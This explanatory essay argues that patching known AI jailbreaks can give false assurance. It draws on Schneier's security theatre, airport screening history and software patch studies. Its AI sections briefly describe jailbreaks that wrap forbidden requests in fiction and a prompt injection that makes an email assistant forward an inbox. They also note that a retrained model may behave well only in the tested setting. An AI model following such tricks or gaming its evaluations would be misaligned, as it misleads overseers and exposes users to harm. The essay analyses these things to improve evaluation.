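# Security theatre in AI safety: when fixing the last attack gives false assurance about the next

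## What security theatre is, and the argument it rests on

Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer. Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, coined the term largely with counterterrorism in mind, and writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed it. In AI, the worry is often about how developers respond to known attacks. Someone finds a way to make an AI model misbehave, and the developer changes the model, or the software around it, until that trick stops working. The developer then tries the trick again and reports that it fails. The report may well be true, but it is harder to determine how much anyone can infer from it about tricks that nobody has tried yet.

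Schneier introduced the phrase "security theatre" in *Beyond Fear* (2003), a book for general readers. He wrote that some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality", a passage quoted in the word-history entry *Security Theater*. He asks five questions of any security measure, listed in the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the book: what it protects, what the risks are, how well it reduces them, what new risks it creates, and what it costs. Security theatre fails on how well it reduces the risks, though the question about new risks will matter too.

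Schneier's later definitions differ on whether security theatre requires intent. In 2007 he described it as security "primarily designed" to make people feel more secure. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) drops the intent and describes measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. Its example is a guard in an office lobby who checks photo IDs, though nobody has explained how knowing that a visitor owns one improves security. The 2009 wording suits AI better because a developer can mean well and still release a fix that does nothing.

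### Feeling safe and being safe

The term rests on a distinction between two meanings of "security". The first is actual security, which depends on how likely various harms are and how much each countermeasure reduces that likelihood. The second is the feeling of security, which depends on how people react to those risks and countermeasures, and can be high when actual security is low, or the reverse. Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, points out that a government or company can therefore make people feel more secure either by making them more secure and hoping they notice, or by leaving their actual security unchanged and hoping they don't notice.

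Whether people notice that a security measure doesn't work depends largely on how often real attacks test it. If a firm sells a useless burglar alarm, crime rates will soon show that it doesn't work. But if a country that has had no terrorist attacks installs a new antiterrorism system and still has none, nobody can tell from that record whether the system works.

The ADE 651 shows how long a sham can last under those conditions. Its British seller, James McCormick, marketed the device, a hand-held wand with a swivelling antenna, as an explosives detector. The Iraqi government bought more than 1,500 of them, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Iraqis' bomb detectors seen as all but useless* (2009). The head of an explosives centre at Sandia, an American national laboratory, told reporters that his staff had tested several such devices and none had beaten random chance. McCormick had based his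 product on a novelty golf ball finder, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *British man gets 10 years in jail for selling fake bomb detectors* (2013). At his fraud trial he said that he had "never had any negative results from customers". That could be true, because almost no cars at a checkpoint carry bombs, so a wand that never finds one will seem right about nearly every car.

### Four terms from AI security

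Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse certain requests. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For instance, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a weapon, but give the explanation when the user asks for a short story in which a character explains it.

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an assistant that manages a person's email might open a message that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and do so. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues call this version "indirect" prompt injection in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt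 Injection Attacks* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan use "prompt injection" more broadly to include jailbreaks as well.

A *safety classifier* is a separate AI model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the classifier can block the request before the main model replies. It may also block a farmer's question about how poisonous a pesticide is. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a *false positive*.

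*Red-teaming* is testing a system by having people or programs try to break it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes this as "methodically probing it as an adversary would". For example, before releasing a model, a developer might give a group of biologists two weeks to try to get dangerous laboratory advice out of it. If 3 of their 100 attempts work, the attack success rate is 3%.

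### Four faults that look alike

People can call a measure security theatre for quite different faults. The ADE 651 did nothing, and any fair trial would have shown that.

Other measures stop only one attack. For example, a filter might reject any prompt containing the exact wording of a jailbreak that has circulated online. It would stop everyone who copies and pastes the jailbreak, which may be most of the people trying to get past the model's safeguards, but it wouldn't stop anyone who rewords it.

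Other measures fail because their builders, who sincerely believed in them, made a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences for AI systems often look very powerful but soon fail against types of attack their inventors had not foreseen. They attribute this to how slow and difficult it is for researchers to attack their own defences in earnest, as they should.

Finally, people can conclude too much from an accurate test result. Suppose a developer learns of a jailbreak that wraps forbidden requests in fiction. Its engineers collect 500 such prompts, adjust the safety classifier until it blocks them all, and publish an attack success rate of zero. A customer, a journalist or the developer's own management would be wrong to take that zero to mean that the model now resists jailbreaks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that such tests are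 informative about a specific set of claims and that testers should state which. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "theater" for presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will not fail in a stated way. A result like the 500 blocked prompts can reflect a real fix and still give false assurance, because it can justify strong confidence about the prompts in the test but almost none about the next jailbreak.

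### The argument

Getting from "the fix works" to "the system is safe against the next attack" takes more than one step. Written out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. **Effect.** The fix stops the known attack.
2. **Coverage.** Attacks to come resemble the known ones.
3. **Stability.** Attackers, or the system itself, will not change in response to the fix.
4. **Independence.** The test was not what the fix was built to pass.

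Conclusion: the system is safe against the next attack.

Effect alone does not imply the conclusion. Suppose the engineers' fix is a list of the 500 prompts, with an instruction to block anything that matches an entry letter for letter. Effect is then true, but the conclusion is false, because a user who changes a single word gets through. Let *K* be the set of known attacks and *N* the set that attackers will use next. Effect is about *K* and the conclusion is about *N*, so the argument also needs a premise that connects the two sets.

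Results on past attacks are evidence about the next one if the test covered attacks that work for the same reason. Jailbreaks that ask for a poem, a stage play or a diary entry look different, but if they all succeed because the classifier treats fiction as harmless, they belong to one *attack family*, a group of attacks that work for the same underlying reason. A fix aimed at that reason works against every member of the family, including those nobody has written yet. It does nothing about a jailbreak that works for some other reason, such as one that spreads a request over a series of innocent-looking questions. Because 500 prompts can all come from one family, the number of families in a test matters more than the number of prompts.

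Opinions differ on how often Coverage holds, and Schneier and Raghavan are pessimistic. They argue that developers can block particular techniques once someone discovers them, but that "an endless array" of others remains possible with today's models. Schneier made the same complaint about counterterrorism in 2009, when he wrote that measures designed to stop the last plot help only if the defenders happen to guess the next one. Even if both claims are right, Coverage could still hold within a single family of attacks, and a fix that blocks a whole family is worth much more than one that blocks a single prompt.

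Even if all the recorded attacks are similar, the fix may change which attacks come next. People who find a prompt blocked try something else, and an *adaptive attacker* goes further, studying the defence and choosing a method to get around it. In the notation above, *N* depends partly on the fix. Attackers used the methods in *K* because they worked, and they have little reason to keep using them once they stop working. Checking Coverage against last year's attacks can therefore give the wrong answer for next month's, even if the answer was correct for last year's.

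The model itself can also make past results a poor guide to future safety. If a developer retrains a model to stop it misbehaving in one setting, the model may learn to behave well only in that setting. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an advanced AI system is safe, raises the related possibility that the system might devise ways of causing harm that the red team had not considered.

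Independence concerns the evidence rather than the attacks. Suppose there are two fixes for the fiction jailbreak, one that removes the underlying weakness and one that memorises the 500 prompts. Both score 500 out of 500 on those prompts, so the score gives no reason to believe that a fix is the better kind. Testing on prompts from the same family that the engineers had never seen would distinguish the two fixes. Kaur's general rule is that a test's value as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between the hypotheses, which the attack success rate alone does not settle. A *fixed test*, which uses attacks chosen in advance and not altered to suit the defence, is especially exposed to this problem once the engineers have seen the attacks. The problem doesn't prove that the fix is narrow, but it removes the reason for thinking it broad.

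The premises can also be partly true. If most future attacks resemble the known ones and attackers adapt slowly, a developer may fairly claim that the next attack is less likely to succeed or will take more work. That is a weaker conclusion than safety, but often a useful one. *Safety Cases* treats red-teaming similarly. Red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so the paper asks developers to argue for something they might be able to show, which is that the team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and AI systems it stands in for. It also asks for a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the system is still far from having the dangerous ability.

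A developer can also avoid relying on Coverage and Stability. An email assistant that cannot send messages cannot forward an inbox to a stranger, whatever instructions an attacker hides in the mail. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injections are possible and restrict what an exposed model can do, for example by dividing a task among several models with different permissions. Such a defence limits what an attacker can achieve by any method, so the developer doesn't have to predict the next one, although someone still has to check that the limits hold.

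### When reassurance is worth having

A false conclusion does little damage if nobody relies on it, and Schneier has defended some security theatre on roughly those grounds. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward where every newborn wears an ankle tag that sets off an alarm at the doors. Kidnappers had taken about 233 infants in the United States over 22 years. With some 4 million births a year, that is about one baby in 375,000, whereas one in 145 died in infancy from all causes. The tags could do little to reduce such a small risk, but new parents who watch staff carry their baby off for tests fear abduction far more than the figures warrant. A cheap tag brings their fear closer to the actual risk. Schneier takes the same view of tamper-resistant seals on medicines, which a syringe can defeat but which calmed a public frightened by the poisonings of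 the 1980s.

So reassurance has value when fear exceeds risk. But Schneier warns that too much theatre makes people feel safer than they are, and he considers most theatre a bad trade-off. By 2009 he was even more sceptical, and wanted leaders to calm the public by behaving calmly themselves.

His essay leaves out what people do once they feel reassured. The mother on the ward hands over her baby with or without the tag, so the tag changes little besides her mood. In other settings, people who feel protected take more risks, which psychologists call risk compensation. De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, in *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, describe an experiment in which participants laid shingles on a real sloping roof inside a virtual scene that put them 20 feet above the ground. With guardrails and a fall-arrest harness, they stepped nearer the edge and leaned over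 it more, and their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%. The effect is not universal. The same paper cites people who chose to wear masks outdoors early in the COVID-19 pandemic and also kept a greater distance from others. Guardrails and harnesses do protect people, and real protection usually outweighs the carelessness it encourages, but a sham has no benefit to offset the extra risk.

At Iraqi checkpoints, police came to use the ADE 651 instead of searching vehicles by hand, so the wand removed a precaution that might have worked. In July 2016, three years after McCormick went to prison, a minibus carrying a 250-kilogram bomb reached the Karradah district of Baghdad. According to NDTV, it would have met at least half a dozen checkpoints on the way, most of them probably still using the wand. Nobody can show that a search would have found that bomb. Schneier also made a small point in the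 wand's favour in *The Doghouse* (2009), that bombers who believed in it may have been harder to recruit. Still, the judge who sentenced McCormick thought that the false sense of security had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries.

Reassurance about AI resembles the checkpoint more than the maternity ward, because people act on it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* says that red-teaming eases the fears of governments and financial backers as well as the public. A company that believes its supplier has dealt with prompt injection may connect the model to its staff's email. An official who believes a jailbreak is closed may let a model go on sale. Schneier could also tell that parents were too afraid, because someone had counted the abductions. No comparable count exists for the gravest misuses of AI, so nobody can say that the public's fear exceeds the risk and needs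 soothing.

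## Airport security: screening for the last plot

Airport screening made the phrase "security theatre" famous, and decades of records on what attackers do after a fix provide evidence about Stability, the premise that attackers will not change in response. Suppose bombs hidden in shoes made up a tenth of the danger to air travellers. A rule that caught every shoe bomb would cut the danger by a tenth if attackers never changed their methods, but it could cut the danger by almost nothing if would-be shoe bombers hid their explosives somewhere else.

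### Four plots and the rules that followed

In December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, a British man, Richard Reid, tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. Passengers and crew overpowered him. American screeners began asking many travellers to take their shoes off, and in 2006 the federal government made this compulsory, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025).

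In August 2006 British police arrested a group who planned to carry liquid explosives, disguised as soft drinks, onto several transatlantic flights. Authorities banned almost all liquids from aircraft cabins, then settled on a limit of 100 millilitres per container. On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab flew from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives in his underwear, where screeners would not have found them by checking shoes or limiting liquids. The explosives burned without exploding. The United States responded by speeding up its introduction of body scanners, which are used to find objects under clothing. In October 2010 someone in Yemen sent two bombs to Chicago, hidden in office printers. They were sent as air freight, so passenger checkpoints could not have stopped them. Several governments halted freight from Yemen and tightened cargo screening.

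No checkpoint caught any of the four plots. Reid and Abdulmutallab reached their seats with their explosives, police surveillance exposed the liquids plot, and a tip from Saudi intelligence led to the printer bombs. Baum (2019), the editor of a trade journal, noted that people in the industry often say aviation security changes only after a major incident, and these rules fit that complaint.

It is harder to say that each rule shaped the next plot. The United States made shoe removal compulsory only in the year of the liquids plot, so the London plotters were probably not reacting to that rule. The last two plots are better evidence of adaptation, because the same branch of al-Qaeda was behind both and switched from using a passenger to using freight within ten months.

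The first three plots also exploited the same weakness. Checkpoints relied on metal detectors for people and X-ray machines for bags, but explosives can contain hardly any metal. In *Metal Detection Technology*, Rawlings (2018) was still asking how relevant the detectors were when many prominent threats contain no metal. The three bombs therefore belong to one attack family, and the rules about shoes and bottles each addressed only one hiding place. A machine that could detect explosives wherever a passenger hid them would have addressed the reason the attacks worked.

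Officials have since given roughly that reason for relaxing the rules. When the United States dropped the shoe rule in July 2025, Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, credited new technology and several layers of screening built up in recent years. TSA's press release, *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), also promised shorter queues and more "hospitality". Members of PreCheck, who pay about $78 for five years and must pass a background check, had been allowed to keep their shoes on since 2013, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025).

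Airports are relaxing the 100ml limit on liquids one by one. Zurich raised its limit to two litres in June 2026 after fitting all 26 of its screening lanes with CT scanners, which build a three-dimensional image of a bag (Adams, *Zurich Airport Raises Liquid Limit to 2 Litres from June 26*, 2026). Shannon, in Ireland, followed in September, crediting upgrades to scanners it had installed in 2021 (Corry, *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres*, 2026). Many European airports keep the old limit. Amsterdam's Schiphol and two other Dutch airports relaxed it, then brought it back in September 2024 to follow new European Commission guidelines, not because the level of threat had changed (Adams, *Schiphol, Rotterdam The Hague, and Eindhoven Airports Reinstate 100ml Liquid Limit*, 2024). A traveller may therefore carry a large bottle out of one airport and have to surrender it on the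 way home, mainly because of equipment and certification rather than the threat of terrorism.

### Metal detectors and the attacks that replaced hijackings

Four plots are too few for statistical analysis, but hijackings were once common enough for it. Hijackers were seizing more than 16 aircraft a quarter worldwide before American airports began screening travellers with metal detectors in January 1973. Airports elsewhere soon did the same.

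Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what happened to other kinds of terrorism when the detectors arrived. They took quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type, and fitted a model that treats all the types together. In simplified form it is

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *B* · *y*(*t* − 1) + *c* · *D*(*t*) + error

Here *y*(*t*) lists how many attacks of each type (hijackings, kidnappings, assassinations) occurred in quarter *t*. The matrix *B* describes how the number of attacks of each type depends on the previous quarter's counts of every type. *D*(*t*) is 0 before the detectors arrived and 1 afterwards, so *c* gives the change in each type of attack that coincided with their arrival, after accounting for past attacks. A researcher who studied hijackings alone would estimate only one entry of *c* and miss any change in the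 other types of attack.

Airport metal detectors coincided with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve aircraft and 7 more assassinations, according to Sandler (2003) in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*. Those three changes add up to about five extra incidents a quarter, though threats and attacks on diplomats also fell.

Economists call this substitution. Enders, quoted in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, compares terrorist groups to businesses trying to get the most from scarce resources. For example, a group with a budget of 100 might be able to stage a hijacking for 10 or a kidnapping for 12, and have little preference between them. It would stage ten hijackings. If metal detectors raised the cost of a hijacking to 25, the group would stage eight kidnappings instead.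 Someone counting only hijackings would see a fall from ten to zero, but total attacks would have fallen only from ten to eight.

Whether the public is better off depends on how much harm the kidnappings do compared with the hijackings. Sandler thinks the replacement attacks were often worse. After the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the walls increased. He prefers policies that reduce terrorists' resources. In the example, halving the group's budget would halve its attacks, whichever kind it chose.

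Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) later reached a similar result, with more caution, in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. They searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found seven that evaluated a countermeasure with reasonable rigour. Pooling the findings on airport screening, they estimated 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was a fall of about one event, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.0, so it was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Lum and colleagues call the pooling exploratory. Most of the studies drew on the same chronologies of incidents, some measured deaths while others counted attacks, and the estimates were not independent. The US Justice Department rates screening "Promising" against hijackings on its CrimeSolutions site, but adds that the findings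 may not apply to the measures airports use today.

Many hijackers in the late 1960s and early 1970s wanted a ride to Cuba or a ransom. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) assembled records of 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003 and modelled the time between attempts. They found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less frequent. But when they separated hijackers by motive, the measures they studied had significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings.

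This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the detectors pushed terrorists from hijacking into kidnapping. If terrorists kept hijacking about as much as before, something else must explain the rise in kidnappings after 1973. The two studies use different data and define events differently, so part of the conflict may come from how they classify attacks. Still, a single starting date in 1973 is weak evidence about cause, because political violence was changing for many reasons that decade. The fall in hijackings is much better established than the claim that the same people turned to other attacks.

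Screening did a great deal of good against hijackers who only wanted to reach Havana. Someone with a single purpose and a copied method may give up when the method stops working. William Landes, an economist who studied American hijackings from 1961 to 1976, estimated that without screening and the higher risk of arrest there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings in 1973–1976, when only 11 took place. Preventing one hijacking may also have prevented others by removing an example to copy. Dugan and colleagues describe earlier work, which found that each successful hijacking for transport in the United States led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful hijacking for ransom to about two.

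### Weapons that screeners missed

All of this assumes that checkpoints stop the threats they screen for. In 2015 testers from the office of John Roth, the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, tried to carry weapons and simulated explosives past American screeners. The Washington Times (2015) reported that they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96%. The testers were ordinary auditors, not smuggling experts. A fix that lets through 96% of known threats fails on the first premise, Effect, regardless of how it handles new ones.

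Roth (2015) described a further round of tests to Congress that November. He blamed the equipment, the procedures and human error, and said his auditors had found "layers of security simply missing". The results were the same at every airport. They did not surprise the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, because its own tests had produced similar results, as Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported. At a U.S. House hearing, a speaker recalled a 2007 leak that had put the failure rate at 75%. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) counted eight covert testing audits by the Inspector General's office since 2004.

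In 2017 the office tested the checkpoints again, briefed members of Congress in private and made eight recommendations. One member called the briefing "disturbing", according to International Airport Review. The office classified the results, but ABC News reported that November that the failure rate was around 80%, citing a source familiar with the results. That would be a small improvement on 96%. The office has a good reason for secrecy, because a published list of gaps would help attackers, but passengers can then judge any progress only from leaks.

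### The cockpit door

The reinforced cockpit door limits what an attacker in the cabin can do, whether they have a knife, a plastic gun, a convincing threat or a weapon that no screener has thought of. Unlike screening, it does not depend on finding the weapon, so its designers did not have to guess the next method of hijacking. It only helps against attackers who want to seize the controls, so it does not protect against a bomb.

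The United States adopted hardened cockpit doors in a hurry. On 19 November 2001 Congress ordered the FAA, the country's aviation regulator, to issue a rule on cockpit security without first seeking public comment. Until then, the door had served mainly to give pilots some quiet. It also had to release air if the aircraft lost pressure and let rescuers reach an incapacitated crew, a Boeing representative told Security Magazine. Strengthening the door against hijackers also made it harder for rescuers to force. While hardened doors were still spreading, Australian safety investigators examined pilots' and cabin crew's concerns about this, according to Defense Daily's *How Cockpit Inaccessibility Adversely Affects Air Safety*.

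On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About four minutes after leaving, the captain asked to come back in. A minute after that, someone began knocking on the door and continued for three and a half minutes. These times come from BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), a summary by France's air accident investigators. According to DW, Lubitz ignored the keypad, the interphone and the knocking, and the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

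The lock worked as intended. It let the person inside keep everyone else out, because its designers had assumed that the danger would come from the cabin. The BEA nevertheless did not call for changes to the door, arguing that no system could guard against threats from both sides, as Euronews (2016) reported. A hijacker could force a captain to use any override that worked from the cabin. Europe's aviation regulator had recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, and many airlines did so, but the BEA declined to make this compulsory. Germany's pilots' union thought the rule would add more risk than it removed, according to The National's *Germanwings probe seeks 'clearer rules' on pilots' mental health*.

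The door has a second gap, because pilots must sometimes open it in flight. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes an American rule, then due to take effect in summer 2025, requiring new airliners to have a secondary barrier that would protect the cockpit while the main door is open. So even a defence that does not depend on the attacker's method can fail for other reasons, in this case because of who is in the cockpit or because the door is open.

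### What the spending buys, and what nobody can count

In 2008, engineer Mark Stewart and political scientist John Mueller compared the cost-effectiveness of hardened cockpit doors and air marshals, the armed officers who fly undercover among passengers. Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) quotes their estimates that the doors reduced risk by 16.67% for $40 million a year and the marshals by 1.67% for $900 million a year. Each percentage point of risk reduction cost about $2.4 million with doors and about $540 million with marshals.

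Those percentages are one sixth and one sixtieth, which suggests they came from assumptions about how much credit to give each measure rather than from a count of foiled hijackings. But the gap is so wide that the doors would still be better value even if the marshals were 50 times as effective as Stewart and Mueller assumed.

In later work, Stewart and Mueller (2013) compare secondary barriers, marshals and armed pilots as parts of a full set of security layers in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*. Their book on the subject concludes that moving money from expensive, weak measures to cheaper, stronger ones could provide the same safety for far less, according to Ohio State University's Mershon Center. However, the 2013 paper assesses measures only against a "direct replication" of the attacks of 11 September, and a measure that is very cost-effective against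 such an attack can do nothing to stop a bomb in the hold.

Defenders of screening reply that its main benefit is deterrence, which is hard to measure because people who see the checkpoint and decide against an attack leave no record. Covert tests don't capture this either, because they only measure how often screeners detect a weapon. Inside Science makes this case and points out that attempts to hijack or sabotage airliners have fallen in each decade since universal screening began.

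The reply has some force, because deterrence depends on what attackers believe. In the model that Dugan and colleagues use, a person attempts a crime when

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × cost

where *p* is the chance of success as the offender sees it. Take someone who fears failure four times as much as he values success. He will act only if he puts his chances above 80%. If he believes that screeners catch half of all weapons, he stays at home, even if they really catch one in twenty. For him the checkpoint is theatre, and it works.

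It would also stop working as soon as he read about the 67 failures in 70 tests. Yet no wave of attacks on American flights followed that leak, which suggests that fear of the checkpoint wasn't holding back many determined people. More likely, there were few such people, or they expected to fail for other reasons. The decline in hijackings over the decades also has other possible explanations. Dugan and colleagues found, for example, that fewer hijackers diverted aircraft to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. Deterrence is probably real, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from the checkpoint.

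### Learning from crashes

The same industry has a much better record with accidents. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean. British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the cabin split at the corner of an opening in its skin. The cause was metal fatigue, which later designers allowed for. After a sudden downdraught brought down Delta flight 191 at Dallas in 1985, regulators required airliners to carry equipment that warns of wind shear. Many such investigations have made fatal accidents far rarer per flight than in the 1950s, even though nearly every change was a response to the last crash.

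Past accidents are a better guide to future ones than past plots are, mostly because the causes of accidents are stable. Storms do not change where they form when pilots learn to avoid them, and aluminium cracks under the same stresses after an inquiry as before it. Last year's accidents are therefore a fair sample of next year's, so long as people keep flying similar aircraft in similar ways. Investigators also have the wreckage, the flight recorders and records of many earlier cases, whereas security planners have only a handful of bomb plots to study and cannot know what bombers will try next.

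But the line between the two is not so clean. Some attackers don't adapt to new defences, as when the hijackers bound for Cuba gave up instead of finding another way. Even a determined bomber cannot change the chemistry of explosives, so a scanner that recognises them is harder to evade than a rule about shoes. Engineering fixes, meanwhile, can shift a load to a part of an aircraft that was never built to bear it. Pilots, mechanics and airlines also respond to safety measures, sometimes by taking more risk, as the roofers did when they had guardrails.

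Accident investigators handled the Germanwings crash, but its cause was a pilot, Lubitz, who had concealed his illness. Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released* recounts that he kept quiet for fear of losing his licence, and that private doctors knew how ill he was but did not tell the aviation authorities, partly because the rules on medical confidentiality were unclear. European regulators recommended the obvious fix, stricter testing of pilots' mental health, but a pilot who expects a stricter test to end his career has more reason to hide his symptoms. The BEA's 11 recommendations therefore also included help for pilots who fear for their licences, so that fewer would benefit from hiding an illness.

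## Software patching: does fixing known flaws leave fewer to find?

Like metal fatigue, a programming mistake remains until someone corrects it, but the people searching for it can choose where to look, as bomb plotters can. Researchers have also catalogued and dated thousands of software flaws, so software is a better place than aviation to test Coverage, the premise that future attacks resemble known ones.

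A patch can help against future attacks by fixing similar flaws along with the one that prompted it, or by removing a flaw that an attacker would have found later. Software makers often miss the similar flaws. It is harder to tell whether patching depletes the supply of flaws, and two well-known studies from the 2000s reached opposite conclusions.

### Penetrate and patch

Much of the software industry relies on what critics call "penetrate and patch". Someone breaks into a program, the maker repairs the flaw that let them in, and the cycle repeats with the next break-in. Marcus Ranum, a security engineer who invented an early kind of firewall, described this cycle as "find a bug, fix a bug" in remarks that USENIX published. He also included it in his 2005 essay "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security".

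Another idea on Ranum's list was "enumerating badness", which means cataloguing known bad things and blocking them. Tech for Nonprofits' *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) reproduces his comparison between the more than 75,000 viruses that a typical antivirus package then recognised and the about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He thought it much easier to list the 30 and refuse to run anything else. A new virus is on neither list, so the antivirus package lets it run, but a computer that runs only the 30 listed programs blocks it. According to Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Ranum accepted lists of bad things for "spot fixes" but not as the main defence.

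Ranum's short list also leaves a gap, because it has to include a web browser, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the browser can do harm without installing a new program. Somebody therefore still has to look for and repair flaws in the 30 permitted programs. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) called this practice of finding and patching flaws essential. Ranum's preferred alternative, building programs securely from the start, does not fix the flawed programs that people already use.

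### Attackers who come back through the same flaw

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, checked whether the zero-days that defenders had caught attackers using against real targets were new, as the lack of a patch might suggest.

Fixing a known flaw often left attackers a variant to exploit. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Maddie Stone (2021) found that six of the 24 zero-days detected that year were variants of publicly disclosed flaws. Some attackers had to change only a line or two of code to get a working attack again. Stone doubts that attackers used one of the six, a Firefox flaw, but she counted it because the official notice said they had. In 2022, at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected by mid-June were variants (Stone,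 2022). Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) puts the full-year count at 17 of 41, including eight variants of zero-days that attackers had used in the previous two years.

The worst case involved an old component of Internet Explorer. Between December 2018 and January 2020, one group of attackers exploited four flaws in it, all of the same type, in which the browser lost track of memory it was still using. One of Microsoft's patches failed on Effect, before Coverage could be considered, because the demonstration of the attack that prompted it still worked on patched computers. Microsoft issued a better patch in November 2019, and two months later defenders caught the group using a near-identical flaw.

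Stone calls a patch *correct* if it completely stops anyone exploiting the flaw, and *comprehensive* if it does so everywhere the same mistake occurs. Many patches are neither, because the maker blocks only the route the attacker used and leaves the underlying mistake in place. For example, suppose a program sets aside 100 slots of memory and an attacker makes it write to slot 150. The maker adds a check that rejects any number above 100. The attacker then asks for slot −5, which passes the check but is also out of bounds. Apple made roughly this mistake in an iPhone patch that set a maximum for a size but no minimum.

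Microsoft's handling of a flaw in a Windows printing component shows both kinds of patch. An attacker could choose which parts of memory the component copied from and to. The first patch, in June 2020, changed the format programs used to pass those locations to the component, but attackers could still choose them. The January 2021 patch checked that every copy stayed inside the area meant for it. That check works whatever format the attacker uses, so it covers the whole attack family.

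Developers can accidentally undo even a complete patch. The developers of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, fully fixed a flaw in 2013, then reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganising their code. Attackers were using it by January 2022, when the developers fixed it again (Stone, 2022). A test rerun after every code change might have caught the mistake in 2016, which is a good reason to keep testing against old attacks.

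These counts measure the share of *attacks* that were variants, not the share of *patches* that attackers got around, which could be tiny. If software makers had patched 10,000 flaws and attackers had come back through variants of 17 of them, only 0.17% of the patches would have failed, but variants would still make up 17 of the year's 41 zero-days. The rise from 25% to 41% is also hard to interpret. Google suggests that patches may have got worse, attackers may have turned to variants more often, or defenders may have become better at spotting them.

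The counts do put a rough ceiling on what better patching could achieve. Complete patches for earlier flaws would have stopped at most 17 of the 41 zero-days in 2022, since the other 24 had no known connection to earlier flaws. Some of the attackers behind the 17 would presumably have found another flaw, much as some hijackers may have turned to kidnapping, but they would have had to spend time and money starting from scratch. Stone's stated goal is to make attackers start from scratch every time defenders catch them.

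### Few flaws or many

Patching a flaw that is unrelated to any other known flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. How often that happens depends on how many flaws the software has.

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and defenders find 10 of them at random and fix them. If an attacker is equally likely to find any of the original 100, there is a 10% chance that the next one he finds has already been fixed. If the program started with 10,000 flaws, fixing 10 makes that chance only 0.1%. A few more years of patching would leave attackers little to find in the first program, but even after decades at that pace, they would have almost as many flaws to find in the second.

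Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used this ratio to ask whether the search for flaws was worth the effort. Publishing a flaw has a cost, because many people are slow to install the patch and attackers can use the announcement against them. Let *C*(pub) be the damage from attacks after publication, *C*(priv) the extra damage if attackers find the flaw first and use it in secret, and *p* the probability that they would have found it. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

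*p* × (*C*(priv) + *C*(pub)) > *C*(pub)

Suppose attacks after a flaw is published do 100 units of damage, and secret attacks would add another 25 if attackers found the flaw first. Publishing then reduces the expected damage only if *p*, the chance that attackers would find the flaw on their own, is above 80%. If the pool of flaws is enormous, *p* is close to zero and the finder would do better to keep quiet.

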